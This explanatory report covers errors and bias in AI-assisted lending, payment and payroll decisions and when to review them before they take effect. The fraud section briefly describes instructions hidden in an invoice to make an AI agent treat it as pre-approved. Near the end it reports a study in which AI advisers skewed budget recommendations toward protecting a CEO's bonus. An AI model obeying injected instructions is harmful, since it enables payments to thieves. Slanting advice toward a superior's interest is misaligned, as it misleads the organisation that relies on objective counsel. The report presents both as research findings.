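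Until September 2017, the model for refinancing student loans also used the "cohort default rate" of the applicant's college, which is the average rate at which its students default on their loans. The attorney general alleges that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. A graduate with a spotless record could lose points because other people from her college had defaulted. Earnest later designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions, so any unfairness in those decisions could carry over.

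Human judgement made the process less consistent. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, individual underwriters could override the model on both approval and price. Earnest had no written policy on when they should do so and no practice for recording overrides. An underwriter could give a discount to someone who worked at a top law firm even if the score implied a higher rate, and some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes. No one reviewed the underwriter's decision to depart from the model, so these overrides were not independent challenge.

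According to the attorney general, Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule harms one group more than another, even if the rule never mentions the group. It also did not test the effect of certain individual inputs or examine its underwriters' decisions for unfair lending. Its policy required the compliance officer to receive a certification that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received one in writing.

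The refusal letters also contained errors. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes omitted educational variables the models used. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. An applicant who was refused a loan because of her college could receive a letter citing something else, and would have had no reason to challenge the college variable.

Earnest must test its lending models every year and keep records of their decisions for four years. The $2.5 million goes to the state, and the attorney general decides whether borrowers receive any of it. Much of the alleged conduct took place before 2019 and involved a simple scorecard whose variables and weights people chose by hand, so the case is not evidence about LLMs.

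### Experiments with otherwise identical applications

An LLM can recommend a lending decision without any training on the lender's own loans. Researchers test these recommendations as they test salary advice, by changing only the clue to the applicant's group.

The best-known early experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made 6,000 versions of 1,000 real American mortgage applications by giving each one three different credit scores and describing the applicant as either Black or white. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points. Eight LLMs from three companies showed similar patterns. Telling GPT-4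 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap to 0.14 points.

Lenders would rarely give a model the applicant's race so openly. In slides for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026), the approval gap was only 1.3 points when the applicant's name was the sole clue to race. The researchers also examined 1,000 actual loans and found no significant difference in how often Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments. The higher interest rates for Black applicants therefore had no evident basis in risk.

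*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also stated race directly, but varied how much loan information the models received. When given only a few details, one model recommended different interest rates by race in 51% of the cases tested. More detailed applications generally reduced the gaps, but four of the five models still showed a larger gap than an earlier analysis of mortgage lending had found after accounting for similar details.

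Newer experiments that rely on names find much smaller racial differences. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name.

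But Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England and write in a personal capacity, also examined the model's internal calculations and found that information associated with race was still present. When they shifted the calculations for approved applicants with White names towards those for Black names at certain points in the model, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Shifting them in the opposite direction had much less effect. Changes to the model's instructions or a small amount of extra training could also produce large racial gaps. A lender would therefore need to retest a model after rewriting its prompt or retraining it.

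*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,909 decisions by four models on hiring, lending and medical triage. It found a consistent effect of race and gender only in hiring, where the effect was small and White men's names scored lowest. The paper also describes a flaw in how researchers often test for bias, which is to compare the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same query. Even if a model treats every group alike, the range among six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two. An earlier draft of the paper had interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

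Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran the largest of these recent tests in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sending 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, approved or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and triage showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. When ranking, the models favoured whoever came first on the list about as much as any racial group, so a lender that asks an LLM to prioritise applications should shuffle them first.

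Vohra and Ravikiran's lending test used only 12 basic applications and was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty in rankings. The models could also recognize obvious bias tests. When asked later, they described rankings of identical applications as bias tests 89% of the time. They rarely described disguised versions, in which the applications varied in quality, this way. The disguised versions also showed no significant bias.

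Loan applications contain clues beyond the race and gender suggested by a name, such as writing style and apparent proficiency in English. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used software to propose possible influences on LLMs' loan decisions, then tested them on up to 2,500 synthetic applications. Five of the seven LLMs approved women about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men. Two Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and three models favoured applicants who appeared proficient in English.

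The models seldom gave these influences as reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where changing it had reversed the decision. In one pair of responses, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a serious obstacle in one and said good credit outweighed it in the other. A reviewer who saw only one of those responses would have found a plausible financial explanation.

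Similar approval decisions can also hide differences in how applicants were assessed. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulated a lender in which several AI agents assessed each application. Clues to the prestige of an applicant's education changed the agents' scores even when approvals barely differed. If the lender used those scores to set interest rates, those clues would affect the rates borrowers paid.

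### Errors in reading a loan file

Many lenders want AI to check documents rather than make the final decision. In *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026), advisers say banks mainly use AI to refresh credit scores, update the value of collateral and compare terms in loan documents, while people decide how much to set aside for bad loans.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 47 questions based on what loan officers had asked a real chatbot. The models had to check synthetic bank statements and application forms, for example to find large deposits or undeclared debts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 77.1% of the questions exactly right and scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. When it had to list transactions, it included at least one incorrect transaction in 36.7% of the questions but did not miss any. Its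 errors would therefore tend to create extra queries and delays for good applicants.

Those extra queries would fall more often on people and companies with non-English names. Toles and colleagues inserted ACH deposits and asked seven models which could be of foreign origin. Across the models, 15.7% of deposits from people or companies with English names were flagged, compared with 74.0% for non-English names. For names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, the figure was 92.4%. This gap is far larger than the one the approval experiments found, and a test of final decisions might miss it because it arises in a routine check.

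Toles and colleagues then had the models rate their confidence in each transaction and discard those they were unsure about. Gemini's overall score rose to 83.6%, but it now missed a transaction in 3.3% of the list questions. A lender that adjusts such a setting is choosing between sending good applicants unnecessary queries and missing problems.

### How payments go wrong

A company could pay the $20,000 invoice from earlier twice without any fraud. Suppose the supplier emails it, hears nothing and sends a scan two weeks later. The agent reads the invoice number as "INV-1047" the first time and "1047" the second, and prepares two payments. A rule that compares the supplier, amount and order number would catch this, although it would also flag two genuine deliveries at the same price. The World Economic Forum reported that in tests of AI agents that check invoices, larger models struggled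 with duplicates because long reasoning introduced doubt into a simple check. A company may do better to leave exact matching to ordinary software.

A fraudster can divert a payment by writing to the company in a supplier's name and giving new bank details. If the agent updates the supplier file, it will match the supplier's next genuine invoice to a genuine order and prepare a payment to the fraudster. The clerk can catch this by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had, but not by comparing the invoice with the altered file.

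Fraudsters can forge a payment instruction without using an invoice. In March 2025, according to Singapore police, criminals used a video call with faked images of senior managers to persuade a company's finance director to transfer about $499,000. The director became suspicious when they asked for more, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money. Fraudsters can also target an AI agent by hiding an instruction in an invoice to treat it as already approved. An agent that fails to separate the document's contents from its own instructions may obey.

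Misreading a document doesn't require dishonesty either. An agent may drop a zero, take the total from the wrong page or miss a credit note. It may also read the figures correctly but misunderstand what to do with them. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, misread instructions accounted for 44% of the attempts with wrong calculations. Some agents paid a full monthly salary twice a month, which would double the annual cost of a $60,000 employee to $120,000. In another 28% of the attempts with wrong calculations, the agents failed to follow standard professional practice.

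The strongest agents in *MBABench-2.0*, a group of Claude and GPT agents, made far fewer mistakes in building the spreadsheets, but no fewer misreadings or errors of professional judgement. These two causes accounted for 85% of the group's faulty attempts, so a reviewer who checks only that the formulas work and the columns add up will miss most of the remaining errors.

A payment can be correct in every detail and still break the organisation's rules. A manager with a $10,000 limit might split a $20,000 purchase into two orders, or an employee might claim a family dinner as a client meal. An approval can also lapse before the payment goes out. An agent can enforce limits only if somebody has written them down, and many of the finance teams in Medius's survey had not.

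### Error rates in payment and bookkeeping work

The accounting software company DualEntry tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting tasks. Bacudo (2026) reported in *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high* that GPT-5.4 came first with 77.3%, so even the best model failed almost a quarter of the tasks. According to ERP News, accuracy exceeded 90% for classifying transactions and making journal entries but fell sharply for closing the books at month-end.

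The test is too small for fine distinctions. Only 13 of the tasks that DualEntry lists concern accounts payable, so one more mistake would lower a model's score on them by almost eight percentage points. DualEntry sells software for this work, and its co-founder used the results to argue that companies need controls around general-purpose models, in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. AI companies have released newer models since the test in March 2026.

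The closest match to the supplier payment is in CFMA's *How Reliable Are AI Agents at Construction Finance* (2026), which describes tasks in which an agent reads an invoice, enters it in the accounts, checks the supplier and prepares the payment in the bank's system. Every model scored zero for reliability on tasks like this, which cross several systems. The score depends on repeated success, and an agent that completes a task 80% of the time has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of doing so five times in a row. An agent can therefore score zero even if some of its attempts succeed, but a company that pays hundreds of invoices a week needs it to succeed repeatedly.

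Errors can also build up. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes a 2025 experiment in which Penrose Labs had models keep a real software firm's books for a simulated year. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's, but they became less accurate as the year went on, so a single early check would have given the firm false confidence.

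### Where automated approval does better

People also make costly mistakes without AI, as Citigroup's payment errors show, so a fair test compares AI with the staff who would otherwise do the work. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that leading models classified 2,000 transactions from four businesses more accurately than outsourced accountants. An independent panel of accountants supplied the correct answers, but Digits sells accounting software and reports that its own product did even better than those models.

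AI can also help accountants without replacing them. MIT Sloan reports research by Choi and Xie in which accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and recorded 12% more detail in the ledger. They also moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as communication and quality checks. A company that reconciles its accounts a week earlier can ask for mistaken payments back that much sooner.

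In lending, the best argument for automation is fairness. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical White borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. Lenders' use of automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access. This does not prove that automation narrowed the gaps, and automated underwriting systems are older and more specialised than LLMs.

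Removing race from the decision does not make approval rates equal. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* finds that race-blind government underwriting systems approve minority applicants less often, and that these applicants tend to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to what they own. Such differences in risk explain most of the gap in lenders' refusal rates. A gap of one or two percentage points remains, at least partly because of risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly.

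Automated underwriting was also associated with slightly larger racial gaps in what borrowers paid. A reviewer who looked only at approvals would see the improvement in access but miss the larger gaps in price.

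## Why check before a decision takes effect

An organisation has little reason to delay a raise or a payment for review if it can easily find and completely undo its mistakes afterwards. The argument for checking beforehand rests on four claims: some errors are hard to reverse, the people they harm often don't know or don't complain, those who made a decision tend to defend it, and a reviewer can catch enough errors to justify the delay. Each claim holds for only some decisions, so the argument supports reviewing some proposals and letting others through without review.

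### Errors that are costly to reverse

A company can often correct an underpayment more easily than an overpayment or a payment to the wrong person. An employer that gives an employee a 2% raise instead of 3% can add the missing amount to next month's pay. If it announces 8% by mistake, it may have to negotiate a lower raise. A company can send a supplier the rest of an underpaid bill, but it may recover nothing if it sends $20,000 to a thief.

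Delay can also do harm that a later correction does not undo. If a bank wrongly refuses a buyer a mortgage, the seller may accept another offer before she wins her appeal. American health insurers often require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. According to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026), patients who appeal a refusal of care after a hospital stay usually wait in hospital for the answer, often for five or six days. The extra days can raise their risk of infections and falls. If the insurer reverses its refusal, it will pay for the care, but the patient has already spent those days in hospital.

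Many errors are easy to reverse, though, and an organisation can make others easier to reverse. It can hold the first payment to a new bank account for a day, or state in a raise letter that the figure is provisional for two weeks. Either measure may cost less than a reviewer, but somebody still has to notice the mistake before the hold or provisional period ends.

### People who never complain

The best figures on how often people contest a decision come from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Private insurers cover more than half its members through Medicare Advantage. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, reports that these insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance that year. Patients and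 their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals, at least in part.

The overturn rate for 2025 was lower, at 67%, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, so it doesn't show that first decisions improved.

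People contest refused health insurance claims even less often. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance that people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov. These customers appealed fewer than 1% of about 85 million refused claims for care from providers in their insurers' networks.

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low number of appeals partly to letters that patients struggle to understand. Many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

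Employees probably complain about pay errors even less often than patients complain about insurance denials. A patient knows that her insurer refused something, and she has a doctor who wants the treatment approved. An employee who should have received a 4% raise may not suspect an error when she gets a letter congratulating her on 3%.

Improving the complaints process is a good remedy for wrongful refusals, but it doesn't catch errors such as paying a supplier twice, because the supplier has no wish to appeal. Mello and colleagues suggest that AI could write clearer refusal letters, identify the refusals most likely to be overturned on appeal and draft the appeals. An organisation could respond to low complaint rates in this way and leave the original decision alone, paying to re-examine only the decisions that somebody disputes.

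### Why appealed refusals are a poor sample

Patients and doctors choose which refusals to appeal, and they are more likely to appeal when the case is strong or the treatment is expensive. Insurers also change their decision when a doctor sends a document that was missing from the original request, so the first refusal may have been right on the evidence the insurer had. For both reasons, the appeal results do not show that four in five of the 4.1 million refusals were wrong.

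Insurers overturn appealed refusals at very different rates for different types of care. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) studied 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that patients and doctors appealed 18% of refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, and that insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals. HealthDay reports that the same insurers overturned 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals.

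Appeal rules also affect the overturn rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this encourages insurers to review the first appeal more carefully, which would raise the overturn rate. Insurers under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, face no such automatic medical review and had an overturn rate of 47%.

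A random sample avoids these problems. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* used a sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. Investigators estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

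According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals in the same year, and insurers overturned just over 80% of those. Out of 1,000 refusals, then, about 130 were wrong, people appealed 75, and insurers overturned about 60. Even if all 60 were among the wrong ones, appeals left 70 wrong refusals in place, more than half of the total. Using the overturn rate to estimate the share of wrong refusals would still overstate it about sixfold. These numbers are approximate because a sample of 250 has a margin of error of about four percentage points and insurers corrected some refusals without an appeal.

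### Defending a decision already made

A manager who approved a wrong figure may stand by it even after someone notices the error. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), a study of what psychologists call escalation of commitment, 240 business students played a company's finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive research money, and others learned that a colleague had already chosen. All then heard that the choice had turned out well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had made a bad choice themselves gave the failing division about $13 million, while those who had inherited one gave it about $9 million.

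Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a 2022 attempt with a mixed outcome. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. The effect may well exist, but an organisation shouldn't assume its managers will always show it.

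An experiment on having to justify one's views bears more directly on timing. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty and university tuition. Participants wrote their thoughts on each policy either before or after they marked their position on a scale. Some believed their answers were confidential, while others expected to justify their positions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown to them. Trained scorers rated the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many sides of the issue a person recognised and how well he or she connected them.

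People who expected to face someone of unknown views averaged 2.05 if they wrote before taking a position and 1.39 if they wrote afterwards. For people who expected no discussion, the order made little difference (1.56 before and 1.64 after). Taking a position therefore narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to defend it.

*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) measured accuracy, which is more relevant to pay decisions than the complexity of people's thoughts about the death penalty. Participants read a stranger's answers to 16 items of a personality test and predicted the answers to 16 more. Those told before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones than those told only after reading them, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

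These results suggest that a check just before payment may come too late to prevent defensiveness. The participants who became defensive had only marked a scale, which is closer to submitting a proposal than to releasing money. A manager who has typed 3% into the pay software may be ready to defend it weeks before anyone tells the employee. To get the benefit that Tetlock and Kim found, the employer would have to tell managers about the review before they look at the files.

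It would also help if managers didn't know what the reviewer wanted to hear. Tetlock and colleagues found that when people could think first and were told that their audience was liberal or conservative, they shifted their stated positions towards that audience. A manager who knows that the reviewer likes small raises may propose small raises.

Self-justification is a better argument for a separate reviewer than for an early one, because a later auditor also has no decision of their own to defend. Dunegan and colleagues tested this idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving later responsibility for a project to someone other than the person who started it. Timing still matters if the auditor needs the original manager's cooperation. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most money into a failing policy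 when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

### When a review repays its cost

A review prevents some losses, but the organisation pays for the reviewer's time and for the good proposals that the reviewer wrongly blocks. It pays on average if

*p·d·*(1 − *r*)*·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*·f·D*.

On the left, *p* is the share of proposals that contain an error, *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss from an uncaught error. Without the review, the company could still recover a share *r* of that loss later, so only the rest counts as a benefit of the review. On the right, *c* is the cost of one review, *f* is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer blocks, and *D* is the cost of each such mistake, including the delay.

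The first three claims all concern *r*, the share of lost money that a company recovers. A company recovers money only if somebody notices the error, admits it and can still undo it. If it notices half its errors and recovers half the money from each of those, *r* is 25%.

Take a finance department that reviews supplier payments. The following inputs are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose 0.5% of payments contain an error, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and the company could recover half of any loss later. Each review costs $15. The reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of correct payments, at a cost of $100 each. The right-hand side is then $15 + 0.995 × 0.02 × $100, or $16.99. The left-hand side is 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.5 × *L*, or 0.0015*L*. Review therefore pays when *L* is above

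$16.99 / 0.0015 ≈ $11,300.

A review of the $20,000 supplier payment costs about $17 and prevents an average loss of $30, while a review of a $2,000 payment costs the same but prevents an average loss of only $3. Both figures assume that *L* is the whole payment, as it would be if the money went to the wrong account. If the likely error is a 10% overcharge, the payment would have to exceed $113,000 for a review to save more than it costs.

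The threshold moves a great deal when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Review pays above |
|---|---|
| None | $11,300 |
| The company could recover nothing later | $5,700 |
| The company could recover 90% later | $56,600 |
| The reviewer catches only 20% of errors | $34,000 |
| Each wrongly blocked payment costs $2,000 | $36,500 |
| 5% of payments contain an error | $1,100 |

The fourth claim is open to doubt because organisations guess at *d*, reviewers' actual performance varies widely between tasks, and reviewers add errors of their own. HHS OIG also examined 250 refused payments for care and estimated that 18% met the rules. Most of these wrongful refusals happened because people overlooked something, such as a document, during a manual review, or because the insurers' systems had faults.

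Prior authorization is a check before commitment, so it gives a rough idea of *f*. If the inspector general's 13% still applied in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 of 52.8 million requests, or 1%. That share is small, but a refusal that keeps a patient in hospital for a week can cost far more than $100.

KFF reports that prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years. That figure covers only Medicare's spending, so it excludes any harm to patients from delays or wrongful refusals. An organisation that counts its own losses in *L* but omits other people's from *D* can make almost any review look worthwhile.

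### Where the rule fails

The formula treats each decision separately, so it fails when many decisions share one fault. The pay software described earlier gives men average raises of 3.1% and equally good women 2.9%, a difference of $120 a year on a $60,000 salary. Suppose an analyst who looks at one raise at a time recognises the bias in 1% of files, and the company could recover half the loss later. Even if the bias is certain to exist, each review prevents an average loss of 60 cents and costs $15.

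The bias adds up to $600,000 a year if the employer has 5,000 men and 5,000 women at this salary, yet by the reasoning above it should review nothing.

The employer should therefore apply the formula to the whole batch. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this year's raises contain such a bias, a statistical test would catch it 90% of the time, and half the loss could be recovered later. The test would then prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × $600,000, or $13,500. If the analysis costs $5,000 and false alarms delay one in twenty unbiased batches, at a cost of $20,000 each, the average total cost is about $5,950. These inputs are also invented, but the test would still be worth running if it cost twice as much.

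The employer has to run the test before it releases any of the raises. Until then, it can find and correct the faulty rule and run the software again within the same budget. Once 10,000 employees have their letters, the employer must either find another $600,000 a year to bring the women's raises up to 3.1% or cut the raises it has already announced to 5,000 men.

An average can mislead in other ways. A company with $3 million in the bank should review a $2 million payment even if the error rate is too low to justify a review under the formula, because the company might not survive losing the money. The formula also treats *p* as constant, but a fraudster who learns that nobody reviews payments under $11,300 will send an invoice for $11,000.

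### Choosing which decisions to review

A threshold is the simplest way to choose which payments to review. Clerks understand it, software can enforce it, and it concentrates effort on the largest losses. But a single threshold ignores that some payments are more likely to be wrong than others. If 5% of payments to newly changed bank accounts are wrong, the formula in the example justifies reviewing those of about $1,100 or more. The company could use that lower threshold for changed accounts and keep $11,300 for the rest.

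Some American insurers exempt providers with good records from prior approval, through "gold card" programmes. Medicare adopted a similar rule for certain medical equipment in December 2025. KFF reports that suppliers can qualify for an exemption if at least 90% of their requests are approved. This saves work on requests that would nearly all pass. But suppliers earn their good records while they are being checked, so it is wise to keep checking a few of their requests.

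The main use of random sampling is to estimate a company's error rate, which the formula requires and few companies know. Suppose a company makes 4,000 payments a month below its threshold and a reviewer examines 5% of them, or 200. At an error rate of 0.5%, the sample will contain one error on average, so the review prevents very little loss directly. But if a careful reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen payments, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The inspector general's review of 250 files likewise gave a better idea of how many refusals were wrong than hundreds of thousands of appeals had.

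Sampling also works against people who cheat repeatedly. If an employee submits 20 false invoices, a 5% sample has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one, provided he can't predict which invoices the reviewer will pick. A single false invoice will probably get through.

Batch review catches shared faults that a threshold and a small sample both miss, such as a pay gap or one supplier's invoices rising 5% every month. It is poor at catching isolated errors, because one salary of $68,100 that should be $61,800 barely moves an average across 10,000 people. An employer setting annual raises would sensibly use all three methods, testing the whole batch, reviewing unusually large changes one by one and drawing a random sample from the rest.

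Whether a decision approves or refuses a request can matter as much as the amount involved. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) notes that Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023. Mello and colleagues therefore recommend letting AI approve the clear cases, so that medical professionals have time to review proposed refusals thoroughly. For supplier payments, approvals need the closer review, because wrongful approvals are the errors that tend to go unreported.

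Checking also takes more work for some tasks than for others. Prove AI, a company that sells tools for auditing AI, argues that approving every item in advance is a meaningful control only where checking an item takes little work compared with producing it. A clerk can compare two account numbers in a minute, but to check a recommendation on a business loan, she may have to redo most of the analysis. If she doesn't have time, she is likely to agree with the recommendation.

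### Later audit and fast correction

For small payments, an audit soon afterwards is often the better choice. If the 4,000 payments below the threshold average $1,000 each, then with the example's other inputs, reviewing all of them in advance would cost about $68,000 a month and prevent $6,000 in losses. An audit that raised the share of losses the company recovers from 50% to 80% would save the same $6,000 without delaying any payments. Software that compares the ledger with suppliers' statements might achieve this for a fraction of what the advance review would cost.

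An auditor also has information that the reviewer lacked. A duplicate invoice that looked normal at first is obvious once the supplier's statement arrives. If the supplier delivers every week, the company can deduct the overpayment from the next bill. It can correct many payroll errors the same way, as long as the employee stays and the law allows the deduction.

An audit is much less useful once the other party has gone. A thief can empty an account within hours, and a candidate who received too low an offer may have started work elsewhere by the time anyone compares it with other offers. An audit is also of little use if the organisation acts on it slowly. The refusals that HHS OIG examined date from June 2019, and the agency that runs Medicare finished carrying out the office's three recommendations in September 2023, December 2024 and July 2025.

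## Whose interests the reviewer serves

The break-even formula depends on the share of errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who spots an error still has to report it, and may prefer not to if the proposer influences his bonus, his promotion or the renewal of his contract. An organisation therefore needs to know whom its reviewers depend on, as well as how good they are at spotting errors.

### What bank supervisors mean by effective challenge

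US bank supervisors have long dealt with this problem in their guidance on models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes, from development through to monitoring. These reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

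The clerk who checks the $20,000 supplier payment could fail to meet any of these conditions. Without expertise, she may not know that new bank details a week before an invoice are a warning sign. Without independence, she may notice the sign but keep quiet because her manager wants the invoice cleared today. Without standing, she may object, but the treasurer may release the payment anyway. A reviewer's standing can also exist only on paper, as the compliance officer's missing fairness certifications at the student lender Earnest suggest.

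The 2011 guidance explicitly linked independence to pay, advising banks to separate challenge from model development and to support it with well-designed compensation. The 2026 text covers the subject more briefly. It mentions conflicts of interest between reporting lines, such as those of the teams that develop and validate models, but adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not the bank's organisational structure. This is sensible up to a point, since a separate validation department can still do careless work. But rigour is harder for an outsider to verify than a reporting line, because it requires examining the reviews themselves.

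SR 26-2 covers models, which the agencies define as complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A credit model like Tiwari's fits this definition, but a spreadsheet that multiplies salaries by 1.03 does not, and neither does a decision to lend to one applicant. Applying effective challenge to a single raise, loan or payment is therefore an analogy, without official backing from SR 26-2.

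Even for models, the guidance has limited force. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, including LLMs, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. It therefore does not cover an AI agent that prepares supplier payments, however large the bank.

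In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has separately requested comments on its examinations of banks' IT, and that request mentions agentic AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that all three agencies were also informally asking banks how they approve, monitor and audit the actions of AI agents.

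The official text closest to a standard for reviewing single decisions is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework the agency issued to its examiners on 4 November. The title is the US administration's name for AI. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains that the framework covers people who approve an AI system's action before it takes effect. These reviewers must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop the action, and just clicking a button is not meaningful oversight. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

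The OCC's list includes information and capacity, which SR 26-2 does not name among its conditions. Both matter more when reviewing a payment than when validating a model, because a validator may have months to ask for documents, while a clerk has only until the bank's cut-off time. But the list leaves out independence. According to National Law Review, the framework mentions independence only in connection with testing whether controls work. A bank could therefore satisfy all four of the OCC's conditions with a well-informed reviewer whose bonus depends on approving the loan, though such a reviewer would not meet this report's definition of independent challenge.

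### An AI adviser that reports to the CEO

A company might consult an AI system in the hope of avoiding conflicts of interest, since the system earns no bonus. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tests whether such a system's recommendations still favour the person it reports to.

Eight models from eight companies advised a fictional business whose CEO would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $9.84 million in half the trials, enough to earn the bonus, and $9.77 million in the other half, $30,000 short. The model then recommended how much to spend on a $75,000 research programme, an $80,000 marketing campaign or a $75,000 piece of equipment. Cutting research or marketing would raise this year's operating income at the expense of later sales. The equipment decision served as a placebo, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several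 years and cutting it would not raise this year's operating income.

So and Imas changed two sentences in the model's standing instructions between versions. These said that the model reported to the CEO, the board of directors or an external auditor, and was independent of the other two. The request that followed named the same recipient. Every version told the model to be objective and to consider long-term value, and none told it to take the bonus into account. They ran each combination 40 times per model, which produced 5,757 usable trials.

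When the CEO's bonus was at risk, models reporting to the CEO increased their recommended cuts to research and marketing by 8.1 percentage points of the budget. The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 points for those reporting to the auditor. On the $75,000 research budget, these increases are roughly $6,100, $2,600 and $3,200. Recommendations on the equipment decision did not detectably change under any reporting line, so the models were not just becoming more cautious about all spending as the company approached its target.

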